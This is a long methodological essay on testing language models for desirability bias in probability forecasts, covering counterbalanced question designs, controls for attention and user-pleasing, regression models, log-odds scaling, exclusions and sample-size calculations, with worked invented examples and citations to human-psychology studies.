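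Results for advice can have the opposite sign from results for forecasts. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly the models would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative, and scored the answers with the same Skew formula. GPT-5.4 scored −37.4 on recommendations, against +10.0 on forecasts, and Llama 3.3-70B scored −69.6 against +13.1. Six of the seven models had negative scores for recommendations. A model's advice is therefore a poor guide to its forecasts, though the negative scores aren't evidence of inconsistency, since an adviser can reasonably be lukewarm about both courses of action.

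Among the studies that measure probability judgments, OptimismBench uses only two of the four wordings, "passes" and "does not pass", and Imel and Qi chose words with a neutral tone. Neither study gives a value for v, so testers should measure it on their own models and questions.

### Outcomes that matter, good or bad

A model may also state a higher probability for an outcome because it is important, whether good or bad, as Vosgerau found in people. He argues that people can be too optimistic or too pessimistic depending on whether they focus on success or failure. A forecasting question directs that focus by naming one of the outcomes.

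In a model, such an effect would raise both answers and produce a positive complement gap without any preference between outcomes. A yes-pull would do the same, but it would also appear on trivial questions. A model could show the first effect without anything like human arousal. People may write about grave possibilities mostly when they have some reason to expect them, and a model could learn that association from their text.

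Drawing attention to an outcome can also make people rate it as more likely. In *Predicting World Cup Results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) promised people money if a particular team won its match. These people gave the team a better chance of winning than people whose money depended on its opponent did, which looks like a desirability bias. In a follow-up, the researchers made one team stand out without offering any money, and people again rated that team as more likely to win. The two effects were very similar in size, according to the working paper by Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2007), who conclude that the apparent desirability bias may only be an effect of attention.

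Reversing which outcome is wanted also changes which outcome the note draws attention to. Changing "I hope she passes" to "I hope she doesn't pass" changes both the wish and the outcome mentioned. The tester therefore needs a control note that mentions an outcome just as prominently without wishing for it, such as "The form has a box to tick if she passes".

A severe outcome can also make a forecaster cautious. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, found that people judged a controllable event more likely when it was extremely bad than when it was closer to neutral, even though the experiment displayed the probability unambiguously. They attribute this to the unequal harm done by overestimating and underestimating the probability, rather than to a built-in tendency for bad outcomes to seem likely.

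For example, suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a flood is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 30%, and an estimate that is too low does three times as much harm per point of error as one that is too high. The estimate with the lowest expected harm is then 25%, rather than the middle value of 20%. A consistent forecaster will put the chance of no flood at 75%, so the complement gap is zero and the midpoint has moved 5 points toward the flood. This kind of caution therefore looks like pessimism, whereas the effect Vosgerau describes looks like a yes-pull.

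Strictly, the cautious forecaster does show a desirability bias, since he raises the probability because the outcome is bad. But he does so to guard against a serious mistake, and someone who relies on his forecast may want him to. A tester can check for caution by telling the model that nobody will act on the forecast, which should shrink any shift that caution causes.

To test whether importance is behind a complement gap, the tester needs events that differ in importance separately from whether one side is better. Here are some examples with invented gaps:

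| Event | Importance | Is one side better? | Complement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee meeting lasts more than an hour | low | no | +4 |
| A friend's team wins a pub quiz | low | yes | +4 |
| A court rules for the first of two rival companies in a billion-dollar dispute | high | no | +12 |
| A patient's operation succeeds | high | yes | +12 |

Here the gap depends on importance, not on whether one outcome is better, so a preference isn't needed to explain it. If the court case had a gap of only 4 points and the operation still had one of 12, importance alone would not explain the difference, and a preference that affects one side more than the other would be a plausible explanation. A symmetric preference would not show up in either case.

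A real test would need many events of each kind. Events in the four groups should have similar probabilities, since gaps tend to shrink when the evidence is one-sided. People who haven't seen the forecasts should rate how important each event is. The hardest group to fill is the one for high-stakes events where neither outcome is better. Even in the court case, a model may be biased toward one of the companies from its training, so invented names are safer.

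## Designing an experiment that isolates desirability

To isolate a desirability bias, the tester keeps the event and the evidence fixed, changes which outcome someone wants, and asks about both outcomes under each wish. The person asking about the exam could be the student's friend in half of the conversations and, in the other half, a rival who will receive a scholarship if she does not pass. The student has attended the same classes and is shaky on the same topics in both halves, so a model that goes by the evidence should give the friend and the rival the same forecast.

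### Reversing the wish in people

Irwin did something similar with cards in 1953. He told undergraduates what share of a deck was marked and asked whether they expected to draw a marked card. On average, 61% expected one when it would win them points, and 48% when it would lose them points, according to Krizan and Windschitl. A habit of answering "yes" would raise both figures and cancel out of the difference between them.

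The early card experiments may also have given students hints, because the experimenter knew what a marked card was worth and asked for the prediction aloud. In *The desirability bias in predictions* (2010), Windschitl, Smith and colleagues prevented this by having a computer show the card's value where only the student could see it. Each deck had two kinds of mark, such as blue and orange, so the 15 students chose between two named outcomes and never had to predict "not marked". The valuable marks varied between students, and the order of the two answers on the screen varied between rounds. Students predicted a mark 68.7% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50.0% when it was worth nothing, and 38.0% when it would cost them a dollar.

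The effect was much smaller when students judged how likely each mark was. In another experiment, Windschitl and colleagues had about half of 46 students slide a marker along a line between the two marks. The average position was 52.8% of the way toward a mark that would win a dollar and 47.8% of the way toward one that would lose a dollar, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) also found that people did not give a color a higher probability when drawing it meant a gain than when it meant a loss. If models resemble people here, a test of their percentages needs to be able to detect a shift of two or three points.

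When Windschitl and colleagues asked for a "statistical assessment" and then for a "hunch" about the same card, only the hunches leaned toward the desirable mark. A tester should therefore choose one phrase, such as "your best estimate of the probability", and use it in every version of the prompt.

*Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) reports an experiment in which two groups had opposite interests in the same number. Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict the price on a later day. Some were "farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and the others were "bakers", who had to buy wheat and earned more if it was low. Everyone saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers', with a standard error of £123, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. Predicting a price involves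 no yes-or-no answer and no negation, so acquiescence and trouble with negation can't explain the difference.

If anything, the true difference may have been larger, because a cautious farmer could deliberately predict a low price so that the accuracy bonus would make up for some of the lost income if the price fell. Thirteen students admitted to deliberately adjusting their predictions, and Mayraz left them out of the main result. Including them reduces the difference to £390.

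In a modified online replication, *Farmers and Bakers*, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) found the reverse. Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than farmers did, with a neutral group in between. They interpret this as pessimism, but hedging would produce the same pattern and would fit their finding that only farmers willing to take risks predicted high prices. However, people hedge only when they have real income to protect, and the study describes payments for accuracy and participation but none that depended on the wheat price. If the profits were imaginary, participants had little reason to want a high or a low price. Either way, Mayraz's result is less secure than its small standard error suggests.

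Engelmann et al. used electric shocks to make an outcome unwelcome. In their first experiment, 60 people briefly saw a striped patch and had to say whether it tilted left or right. One of the two tilts meant a one-in-three chance of a mild shock within the next eight seconds. Because that tilt changed during the experiment, a habit of answering "left" would improve accuracy on left tilts both when they meant a shock and when they didn't, so its effect cancels out. Answers had no effect on the shock, and correct ones could earn money. People were right 72.3% of the time on safe patches and 68.6% on patches that could bring a shock. Across all four experiments, three of which used losses of money instead of shocks, the figures were 78.0% and 69.7%.

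Engelmann et al. added rounds in which no loss was possible, to check whether fear had made people careless. In the second experiment, accuracy was 71.2% in these neutral rounds, 60.3% for patterns that could bring a loss and 77.0% for safe ones. A wish for the pattern to be safe explains both differences from the neutral rounds, while carelessness could explain only the drop.

These participants were judging something already on the screen, so the result may not carry over to forecasts. But it is another reason to use events with mixed evidence, because the bias was larger for patterns that were hard to tell apart. Mayraz likewise found a larger difference on charts that left students less sure. In a later series of experiments, Windschitl and colleagues raced toy cars down a board and gave each student a reason to prefer the blue or the yellow team. Every student saw the same twelve pairs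 of cars, and the preference affected predictions more when the two cars looked equally fast.

### Four questions about one exam

Let E be the event that the student passes. As before, p is the undistorted chance of E, a is the yes-pull, n is the amount that a "not" adds to an answer, and d is the desirability shift. The friend wants E and the rival doesn't, so d changes sign between them. Here is an invented model with p = 60, a = 8, n = −4 and d = 3, all in percentage points:

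| Who asks | Question | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Passes? | y₁ = p + a + d | 71 |
| Friend | Does not pass? | y₂ = 100 − p + a + n − d | 41 |
| Rival | Passes? | y₃ = p + a − d | 65 |
| Rival | Does not pass? | y₄ = 100 − p + a + n + d | 47 |

To find the desirability shift, the tester adds the two answers about an outcome that the person asking wants (y₁ and y₄), subtracts the other two, and divides by four:

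d = (y₁ − y₂ − y₃ + y₄) / 4 = (71 − 41 − 65 + 47) / 4 = 3

The undistorted forecast, the yes-pull and the negation effect all cancel because each outcome appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Adding all four answers removes p and d instead:

a + n/2 = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ − 200) / 4 = (224 − 200) / 4 = 6

For probabilities between 0 and 1, the 200 becomes 2. The result is the yes-pull plus half the negation effect, here 8 − 2. The tester can't separate these two effects using the four cells, but can find d without separating them.

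She could also have found d from the two questions about passing, since (71 − 65) / 2 = 3. But this works only if the yes-pull is the same for the friend and the rival. Suppose a model has no preference and no trouble with "not", but the friend's warm message makes it more agreeable, so it adds 8 points to its answers to the friend and only 2 to its answers to the rival. It answers 68 and 48 to the friend, and 62 and 42 to the rival. The two questions about passing give a false desirability shift of (68 − 62) / 2 = 3 points, while all four give (68 − 48 − 62 + 42) / 4 = 0. This is the main reason to ask about both sides under each wish. Such a difference in yes-pull could plausibly happen, since even a note about coffee made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent.

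The complement gaps provide a check. The first model's gap is 12 points with both the friend and the rival. The agreeable model's gap is 16 points with the friend and 4 with the rival, so the message changed something other than the desirability of the outcome.

The estimator also separates the three invented forecasters that the complement gap doesn't distinguish. If they want what the asker wants, d is 15 for the consistent optimist, 0 for the yes-leaner, and 7.5 for the one-sided optimist, who adds 15 points to wanted outcomes and leaves unwanted ones alone. Vosgerau found that having something at stake makes both outcomes seem more likely. An effect like this raises all four answers equally, so it doesn't change d.

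### Adding wording, order and labels

All four questions use the verb "pass", so a response to the tone of that verb can't imitate a desirability shift here. It may still be worth varying the verb, since a result that holds only for "pass" would be of limited use. With the four sentences from the previous section, the friend and the rival each ask four questions. The invented model from that section (p = 60, a = 5, n = −4, v = 3 and d = 2) would answer as follows:

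| Sentence | Friend asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| The student passes | 70 | 66 |
| The student does not pass | 42 | 46 |
| The student fails | 40 | 44 |
| The student does not fail | 60 | 56 |

The same rule works for any balanced number of cells. The tester averages all the answers about wanted outcomes, subtracts the average for unwanted outcomes, and halves the difference. The wanted outcomes are the friend's 70 and 60 and the rival's 46 and 44, which average 55. The other four average 51, so d = (55 − 51) / 2 = 2. The friend's answers alone gave only p + d = 62, but the rival's give p − d = 58, so the undistorted forecast p is 60.

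Reversing the wish also controls for any hopeful tone in the phrase "does not fail". The phrase sounds the same when the rival asks, but it then describes the outcome the asker doesn't want, so comparing the two versions cancels the effect of its tone.

If the model answers "yes" or "no", the tester should also list the two options in both orders, which doubles the eight cells to sixteen. Labelling the options A and B, and swapping the labels in half of the conversations, doubles the number again. If the model writes a percentage instead, the tester needs neither step. Even sixteen cells are practical, since 50 events with five repeats of each question take 4,000 short conversations.

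### Setting up the comparison

Each question should again have its own conversation, because a model given both the friend's message and the rival's can easily infer the purpose of the test. Separate conversations also avoid a problem psychologists face, which is that a person may remember the first version of a question when answering the second. However, this setup can't detect a preference that builds up over a long exchange in which the user keeps returning to their hopes. To study that, a tester could write a long exchange in advance and add a single question to the end of each copy.

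Every event should appear in every cell. If some events are assigned to the friend and others to the rival, the result depends partly on which events each of them gets. If the undistorted chances vary between events with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the averages of two separate sets of 50 events has a standard error of 4 points, which is larger than many of the shifts a tester would be looking for. Using the same 50 events under both wishes removes this source of error.

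Choosing between invented and real events is harder. With invented events, the tester can put all the evidence into the prompt and make either outcome the one the user wants. The model can't already know the answer or have a favorite among the people involved. But an invented story may look like a test, and a preference that matters in practice may concern real things. For example, Betley and colleagues compared Anthropic with OpenAI, and a made-up company could hardly have revealed a preference for the model's own maker. Their comparison changed whose money was at risk but kept the event fixed. Since a burst bubble would presumably be bad news for an investor in either company, the comparison didn't change which outcome was welcome. To reverse the wish, the tester would need to add users who have bet on a crash, and would ask each user's question from both sides. Starting with invented events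 and then repeating the test on a smaller number of real ones seems the best use of effort.

A neutral condition shows where a shift comes from. The midpoint of each person's two answers, calculated as for any pair of opposite questions, is ½ (71 + 59) = 65 for the friend and ½ (65 + 53) = 59 for the rival. If the midpoint is 62 for someone with no interest in the result, hope and dread shift the forecast equally. If it is 59, the whole shift comes from the friend. The neutral message should be about as long as the others, because adding any message can change the answers. The neutral condition adds 50% more questions and isn't used in the formula for d, so a tester with a small budget could omit it.

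The exam probably has no neutral condition either. Most people would rather a student passed, and perhaps most models' forecasts reflect the same preference. If a model adds 5 points to the probability of passing for this reason, and another 3 points to whichever outcome the person asking wants, it adds 8 points for the friend and 2 for the rival. The estimator then gives d = 3 and includes the constant 5 points in its estimate of p, because it measures only the preference that the tester reverses. A better event is one with no built-in appeal, such as a committee meeting lasting more than an hour, to which the tester can attach good or bad consequences.

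### What else changes with the wish

A wish can contain evidence. Someone who has put their savings into a startup has probably looked into it, and so has someone who has bet on its collapse. Suppose half of all startups are strong, with a 60% chance of surviving the year, and half are weak, with a 40% chance. If three quarters of the startups that people invest in are strong, and three quarters of those they bet against are weak, a model with no preference should say 55% to the investor and 45% to the person betting on a collapse. All the answers are perfectly consistent, and yet the estimator gives

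d = (55 − 45 − 45 + 55) / 4 = 5

Asking about both sides doesn't help here, because the wish gives a sensible forecaster a real reason to change the forecast. A tester can make the wish uninformative by stating in the prompt that a coin toss decided who would gain from which outcome, or that the person asking knows only what the prompt contains. Mayraz used chance in this way, assigning the roles of farmer and baker at random. To check whether the change worked, the tester can ask the model, in separate conversations, whether the person's stake is a reason to think the startup will survive.

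A wish also draws attention to one outcome. In the study by Bar-Hillel and colleagues, drawing attention to a football team was enough to raise its judged chances. Naming both outcomes in every message helps, as in "If she passes, the scholarship stays with her, and if she does not pass, it goes to me." But the outcome with the interesting consequence may still stand out.

The tester should therefore run all four cells again with a consequence that nobody cares about. For example, the office prints the results on blue paper if the student passes and on white paper if she does not, and the colors swap in the other half of the conversations. The prompt emphasizes the outcome printed on blue paper as strongly as the real message emphasizes the wanted one. If the estimator gives 5 points for the real wish and 4 for the blue paper, attention explains most of the shift and only 1 point may be due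 to desirability. Matching the two messages for prominence takes some care, since a scholarship is more interesting than blue paper. It would help to have people who haven't seen the forecasts rate how much each message draws attention to one outcome.

A model's forecast may also shift toward what the user would like to hear. Rotter made a similar objection to the early card experiments in 1954, as Krizan and Windschitl describe. A student who says he expects a winning card may only be expressing a wish, since nothing forces him to separate what he expects from what he wants. For a model, the simplest control is to make the outcome desirable to someone who will never see the answer. The user could be a clerk with no interest in the exam, who mentions that the scholarship will go to a stranger if the student does not pass. If the forecast shifts when the user would gain but not when a stranger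 would, the shift probably comes from a tendency to please the user.

Whether this counts as desirability bias depends partly on the definition. The stated probability changes because someone wants the outcome, so it meets the definition used here. But a developer would correct flattery differently from a model's own tendency to predict good outcomes, and a user with no stake in the outcome would never encounter the flattery. Reporting the shift separately for outcomes the user wants and outcomes a stranger wants is more useful than arguing about the name.

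The model might also believe that its forecast can affect the outcome. For example, an encouraging forecast could help the friend's student pass. Engelmann et al. worried that their participants might similarly think their answers determined whether the loss occurred. About 77% of those they asked afterwards understood that they didn't, and the bias was 8.3 percentage points both in this group and among the rest. In a prompt, it is enough to say that nobody involved will learn of the forecast until the result is known.

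This message combines most of these controls: "A charity has tossed a coin. Because of the toss, it will pay for 100 eye operations if the meeting lasts more than an hour, and for none if the meeting finishes within the hour. Nobody at the meeting knows this, and nobody will see your forecast until it is over." The reversed version swaps "100 eye operations" and "none". Because a coin toss decided which outcome funds the operations, the charity's offer gives no evidence about how long the meeting will last. The user gains nothing from either outcome, and the forecast can't affect the meeting. The message doesn't control for attention, which requires a separate version, perhaps with 100 sheets of blue paper in place of the operations.

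The drawback is that the situation is contrived. A model that ignores the charity may still shift its forecasts toward what a nervous founder hopes for, so it's worth running the test with ordinary wishes too. If the shift appears only with ordinary wishes, the tester can add the controls one at a time to find out which one removes it.

### Outcomes that are good for everyone

For some outcomes, such as a child's leukemia returning or a vaccine failing, the tester can make the wish for a good result only a little weaker or stronger. She can't reverse it, because no reasonable person hopes for the bad result. She could invent a villain who does, but the model might refuse to answer or be influenced by the villain's character. She could attach a reward to the bad result, such as 100 eye operations, but a failed vaccine would probably still be unwelcome. This is a serious limit, because a general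 bias toward good news would matter most for these outcomes.

The alternative is to compare forecasts with what happened. The tester collects real questions with one clearly good and one clearly bad outcome, whose answers became known only after the model's training data ended. She asks the model for the probability of each outcome in separate conversations, with web search off. In about half of the questions, she words the good outcome with "not". For each question she takes the average of P(good) and 1 − P(bad). She then averages these values across questions and compares the result with how often the good outcome occurred.

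Suppose a model's answers to 200 such questions average 66% for the good outcome and 50% for the bad one. The bad-outcome answers imply a 50% chance of the good outcome, so the combined forecast is ½ (66 + 50) = 58%. The good outcome occurred in 104 of the 200 cases, or 52%, so the model was 6 points too optimistic. If the tester had asked only about the good outcomes, she would have reported an excess of 14 points, 8 of them due to yes-pull.

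Even the 6 points may be luck, since another 200 questions of the same kind would have turned out somewhat differently. If the outcomes are independent, the standard error of the observed share is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 points. The excess is only 1.7 standard errors, and a 95% interval for it runs from about −1 to +13 points, so the result is inconclusive. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true excess of 6 points, the tester would need roughly 540 questions. For 3 points, she would need more than 2,000. Questions that share a cause, such as twenty about the same epidemic, count for less than their number suggests.

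Repeating each question many times makes the 58% more precise, but it doesn't solve this problem because the uncertainty is in the 52%, and each event happens only once. The four-cell experiment avoids the problem because it compares the model's answers with one another, so we don't need to know how the exam turned out.

Even a clear excess would show only over-optimism, which need not come from desire. The model may have read much more about startups that survived than about those that closed. Or it may overrate the chance of any change, and many good outcomes are changes, such as a new drug winning approval or a ceasefire taking hold. The tester can check the second possibility by adding questions about neutral changes that are about as likely as the good outcomes, such as whether a company will move its headquarters. If the model overrates these by 6 points too, desirability isn't needed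 to explain the excess. If it forecasts them accurately, a desirability bias becomes more plausible, but gaps in its knowledge of drugs or ceasefires could still be the cause.

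## Analysing the results

The tester first averages the repeats of each question, which leaves four numbers per event. She combines these into one desirability shift with the formula she used for the exam, and then averages the shifts over all the events. Here are three invented events, each with an outcome E that one person wants and another does not:

| Event E | Wants E: "E?" | Wants E: "not E?" | Wants not-E: "E?" | Wants not-E: "not E?" | Shift |
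|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student passes | 71 | 41 | 65 | 47 | +3 |
| The meeting lasts over an hour | 48 | 60 | 50 | 58 | −1 |
| The bill passes | 36 | 73 | 27 | 80 | +4 |

The average shift is 2 points. The last column has a standard deviation of 2.6, and dividing this by the square root of the number of events gives a standard error of 1.5. Three events are therefore far too few to tell this shift from chance.

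### Events count, calls don't

Asking about the same exam a hundred times gives a precise answer about that exam, but it says nothing about how the model treats other events. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from all the questions the tester could have asked. With n events and K repeats of each, the variance of the average is

(variance between events + variance between repeats / K) / n

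Repeating the questions reduces the error from random variation in the answers, but not the error from real differences between events. Suppose the true shift varies between events with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and random variation adds an error of 2.5 points to each event's measured shift. With 60 events asked once each, the standard error of the average shift is 1.03 points. Asking each event five times reduces it only to 0.99. A tester who treated the 300 sets of answers as independent would report 0.46, and might wrongly conclude that there is a bias.

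Events can also resemble one another. Ten exam stories that differ only in the student's name are closer to one event than to ten, so the tester should group them before computing the standard error. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) likewise counts six paraphrases of a question as one unit.

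The right unit of analysis depends on the claim, and for a claim about small models in general it is the model. Cho and Koshiyama report that small models are 2.9 points more optimistic than large ones, with a p-value of 0.00009. Their regression accounts for differences between scenarios but not for differences between models of the same size, and they tested only sixteen models. If we treat each model's published score as one observation, the small models average 9.3 and the large ones 6.4, but the difference has a standard error of about 3.4, so it is weak evidence that small models in general are more optimistic.

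### A regression with every term

The simple average is enough to estimate the desirability shift. A regression estimates the other effects too, and copes better if some answers are missing. For the design with four sentences and two askers, the tester gives each question four codes:

- W is +1 if the question names the outcome the asker wants, and −1 if it names the other one.
- S, the side asked, is +1 for E and −1 for its complement.
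- N, the polarity, is +1 if the sentence contains "not", and −1 otherwise.
- V, the valence of the verb, is +1 for "pass" and −1 for "fail".

The model is then

answer = β₀ + β₁W + β₂S + β₃N + β₄V + β₅WS + β₆WN + β₇WV + (u + sS + wW) + error

The terms in brackets let each event have its own general level (u), probability (s) and response to the wish (w).

For the invented model that gave the friend the answers 70, 42, 40 and 60, β₁ is the desirability shift of 2 points. β₂ is 10 because the undistorted forecast of 60 is 10 above the midpoint. β₃ is −2, half the negation effect, and β₄ is 3, the effect of the verb. β₀ is 53, which is 50 plus the yes-pull of 5 plus half the negation effect. N × V has no separate term because the verb and the "not" together determine which side the sentence describes.

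Leaving out w would be a serious mistake, because the regression would then fit the same effect of a wish for every event, and its standard error for β₁ would usually be too small. Garrett and Sharot (2023) make the same point in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* about experiments on people, where each participant needs a separate effect. They write that they do not consider the regression valid without these separate effects.

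The interaction WS deserves the most attention. Its coefficient, β₅, is a quarter of the difference between the friend's complement gap and the rival's. The agreeable model in the previous section had gaps of 16 and 4, so its β₅ is 3, while its β₁ is zero. If β₁ and β₅ are both 3, the wish moves the answer by 6 points when the question names E and by nothing when it names the complement. A one-sided preference would produce these answers, but so would a symmetric preference of 3 points combined with a message that makes the model more agreeable.

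WN and WV show whether the wish has a different effect in sentences with "not" or with "fail". If β₁ is positive only because of the affirmative sentences, the tester should say so.

### Near 0 and 100

So far, every effect has been a fixed number of points. This can't be right near the ends of the scale, since yes-bias can't raise a 95% forecast by 10 points.

Log-odds avoid the problem. The log-odds of a probability p, in per cent, are ln(p / (100 − p)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. Two probabilities that add up to 100% have opposite log-odds, such as +2.20 for 90% and −2.20 for 10%, so the log-odds of consistent answers to a question and its negation sum to zero.

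Suppose the evidence gives E a 10% chance, and the model adds 0.4 to the log-odds of whatever the question names. It also adds 0.2 if the asker wants that outcome, and subtracts 0.2 if the asker wants the other one. After rounding, its answers are:

| Asker | Question | Answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants E | E? | 17% | −1.59 |
| Wants E | Not E? | 92% | +2.44 |
| Wants not-E | E? | 12% | −1.99 |
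| Wants not-E | Not E? | 94% | +2.75 |

The usual formula gives a desirability shift of (−1.59 − 2.44 + 1.99 + 2.75) / 4 = 0.18, which differs from the true 0.2 because of rounding to whole percentages. In percentage points, the shift is (17 − 92 − 12 + 94) / 4 = 1.75. The same preference would produce a shift of about 4.8 points for an event with even odds, so two testers using different events could correctly report different sizes in points for the same preference.

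Measuring gaps in percentage points can also create a false interaction. Here the gap is 9 points for the first asker and 6 for the second, although the yes-bias in log-odds is the same for both.

The drawback of log-odds is that they are infinite for answers of 0% and 100%. The tester has to clip these answers, which means replacing them with less extreme ones, and the choice of bounds is arbitrary. An answer of 100% counts as 5.3 if she clips at 99.5%, 4.6 at 99% and 2.9 at 95%. When Li and colleagues clipped at 1% and 99%, 18.1% of the first-token answers from Qwen were at a bound, compared with 0.5% of Jev's. Their measure of the difference in inconsistency between the two systems was 1.74, which fell to 1.24 when they clipped at 5% and 95%.

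It seems best to choose events with probabilities between about 20% and 80%, where the percentage-point and log-odds scales nearly agree, and to report the shift in percentage points. The tester can then check the result in log-odds, using a clipping bound fixed before seeing the answers, because a shift that appears on only one scale is not robust.

### Answers pulled toward the middle

A model can be perfectly consistent, have no preference and still look hopeful. Suppose it is reluctant to give extreme answers, and reports

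50 + 0.6 (p − 50)

when the evidence supports p. If a welcome event has a 10% chance, the model says 26%, and it gives the complement 74% instead of 90%. The two answers sum to 100, and their log-odds sum to zero, so the complement check finds nothing wrong. Yet the forecast is 16 points too hopeful. If the event were unwelcome, the same 26% would look 16 points too gloomy.

Reversing the wish removes the problem. The model answers 26% and 74% whichever outcome the asker wants, so the shift is (26 − 74 − 26 + 74) / 4 = 0. Compression can still make a real preference look smaller. If a wish moves the underlying forecast by 5 points in either direction and the compression factor is 0.6, the stated shift is 0.6 × 5 = 3 points.

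Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) point out in *Unrealistic comparative optimism* that random error is enough to compress estimates, even without any reluctance to give extreme ones, because the scale has ends. Someone who misjudges a 2% risk can be at most 2 points too low but up to 98 points too high, so estimates of rare events are too high on average and estimates of common events too low. *Regressive Judgment* adds that a systematic bias appears when this pull toward the middle is stronger for some targets than for others.

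Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, used compression and two related effects to question the well-known finding that people are unrealistically optimistic about their own risks. In the usual study, people rate their own risk of something bad against the average person's, from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely), and most rate theirs below average. But suppose 6% of people will get lung cancer and everyone already knows their own fate. The 6% answer +3, and the others answer a cautious −1. Because the scale stops at +3, the 6% can't offset the majority, and the average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76 even though nobody is unrealistically optimistic.

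If the argument is right, people should look pessimistic about good events that are rare, which optimism would not predict. Harris and colleagues asked 102 students about 40 events, including rare good ones. The students rated themselves less likely than average to experience both the bad events and the good ones. Perceived frequency explained 58% of the variation between events, and desirability had no detectable effect of its own. The direction of the artifact depends on the measure, since rare good events produce apparent pessimism in these comparative ratings but produced apparent optimism in the compressed forecast above.

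*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* defends the finding. It argues that the criticism applies mainly to one of four ways of measuring optimism, comparing a group's average rating with the average risk, and that even there the criticism is less damaging than it seems.

A related dispute is whether people revise their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, simulated people who revise at random, without bias. These simulated people appeared optimistic about bad events and pessimistic about good ones when most of the events were rare, but both effects vanished when the events' frequencies centred on 50%. Real people still responded more to good news when the events were centred on 50%. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, then reported lopsided revision even for neutral events,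 which suggests an artifact, but Garrett and Sharot found no such lopsided revision in 100 new participants.

The two camps disagree about whether people are optimistic, but both accept that a lopsided set of events can make people look optimistic when they aren't. This matters most when the tester can't reverse the wish and has to compare forecasts with what happened. If good outcomes occur 20% of the time, the compressed model will forecast them at 32%. Its forecasts for equally rare neutral events should be too high by the same amount.

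### What exclusions can do

Every exclusion in a test like this one can change the result, including some that sound like ordinary cleaning.

Some testers drop answers of exactly 50%, treating them as disguised refusals. Cho and Koshiyama do this, and the share they drop ranges from 2% to 30% depending on the model. In their data, keeping these answers changes no model's score by more than 1.3 points, but the effect can be larger. If a model answers 50% to all four questions for half of the events and shows an average shift of 4 points on the rest, dropping the 50% answers doubles its overall average shift from 2 points to 4.

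Removing pairs with large complement gaps can hide a real preference effect. Suppose a preference adds 24 points to the wanted outcome in 20 of 60 events and has no effect on the unwanted outcome. The shift is 12 points for those events and 4 points overall. The gap for those events is 24 points, so a rule that removes pairs with gaps above 20 would delete every event that shows the preference and leave a shift of zero. Cho and Koshiyama used the same threshold more sensibly, to flag scenarios whose wording needed review. A tester who wants to remove badly worded pairs should choose them using answers from the neutral condition, before looking at the other answers.

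Refusals can distort average forecasts when they are more common for bad outcomes. Suppose a model is asked about ten patients, five with a 10% risk of dying and five with a 50% risk. It estimates all ten chances of survival correctly, and they average 70%. But it declines to estimate the risk of death for four of the high-risk patients. The remaining six estimates average 17%, while the true average for all ten patients is 30%. The model therefore appears to underestimate the risk of death, even though every estimate it gave was correct.

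Keeping only events with all four answers restores a fair comparison, but the result then applies only to events on which the model never refused. The tester should report the number of refusals for each cell. She can also fill in each missing answer with 0 or 100, whichever is worse for her conclusion. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) did this when testing whether asking for five estimates instead of one changes a model's biases. For Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort, one comparison gave an effect of 1.64 points on 89 complete items, with an interval from 0.09 to 3.24. Filling in the ninetieth item this way reduced the effect to 1.14 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 3.18, so it was no longer significant.

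Garrett and Sharot allege that their critics removed about 2.5% of trials as outliers after seeing the data, and that this made at least one result significant. A tester can avoid such suspicions by publishing her exclusion rules in advance and reporting the result with and without each exclusion.

### How many events

Suppose the shift varies between events with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 60 events, the standard error is 8 / √60 ≈ 1.0. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% level, the true shift must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 2.9 points here. Turning this around gives the number of events needed:

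n = (2.8 × standard deviation / shift)²

Detecting a shift of 2 points requires about 125 events, and detecting a shift of 1 point requires about 500. People's stated probabilities seem to shift by only 2 or 3 points, so 60 events would be barely enough if models resemble people.

The standard deviation has to come from a pilot. In OptimismBench, the standard deviation of the complement gap across scenarios was 6.4 to 11.9 points, depending on the model. The desirability shift may vary less because it averages over four answers, so 8 points is probably a cautious guess. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, automates a similar calculation for tests scored as right or wrong.

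### Showing that a shift is negligible

A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. Jhang says this of his 33 non-significant comparisons and doesn't treat them as evidence of no effect.

To show that a shift is negligible, the tester first decides how large a shift would matter, say 2 points. She then computes a 90% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. If the whole interval lies between −2 and +2, she can reject shifts of 2 points or more in either direction, each at the 5% level. With 60 events and an estimate of 0.2, the interval runs from −1.5 to 1.9, so the shift is negligible by this standard. With an estimate of 0.8, it runs from −0.9 to 2.5. That interval includes both zero and shifts above 2 points, so the result is inconclusive. If the true shift is zero, she needs about 140 events for an 80% chance of showing that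 it is negligible.

The tester has to fix the 2-point limit in advance, as Kaplan recommends, or they will tend to set it just outside the interval. Kaplan also compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. Here, the tester can randomly split the repeats from the neutral condition, label one half "friend" and the other "rival", and run the whole analysis. A clear shift would point to a mistake in the analysis.

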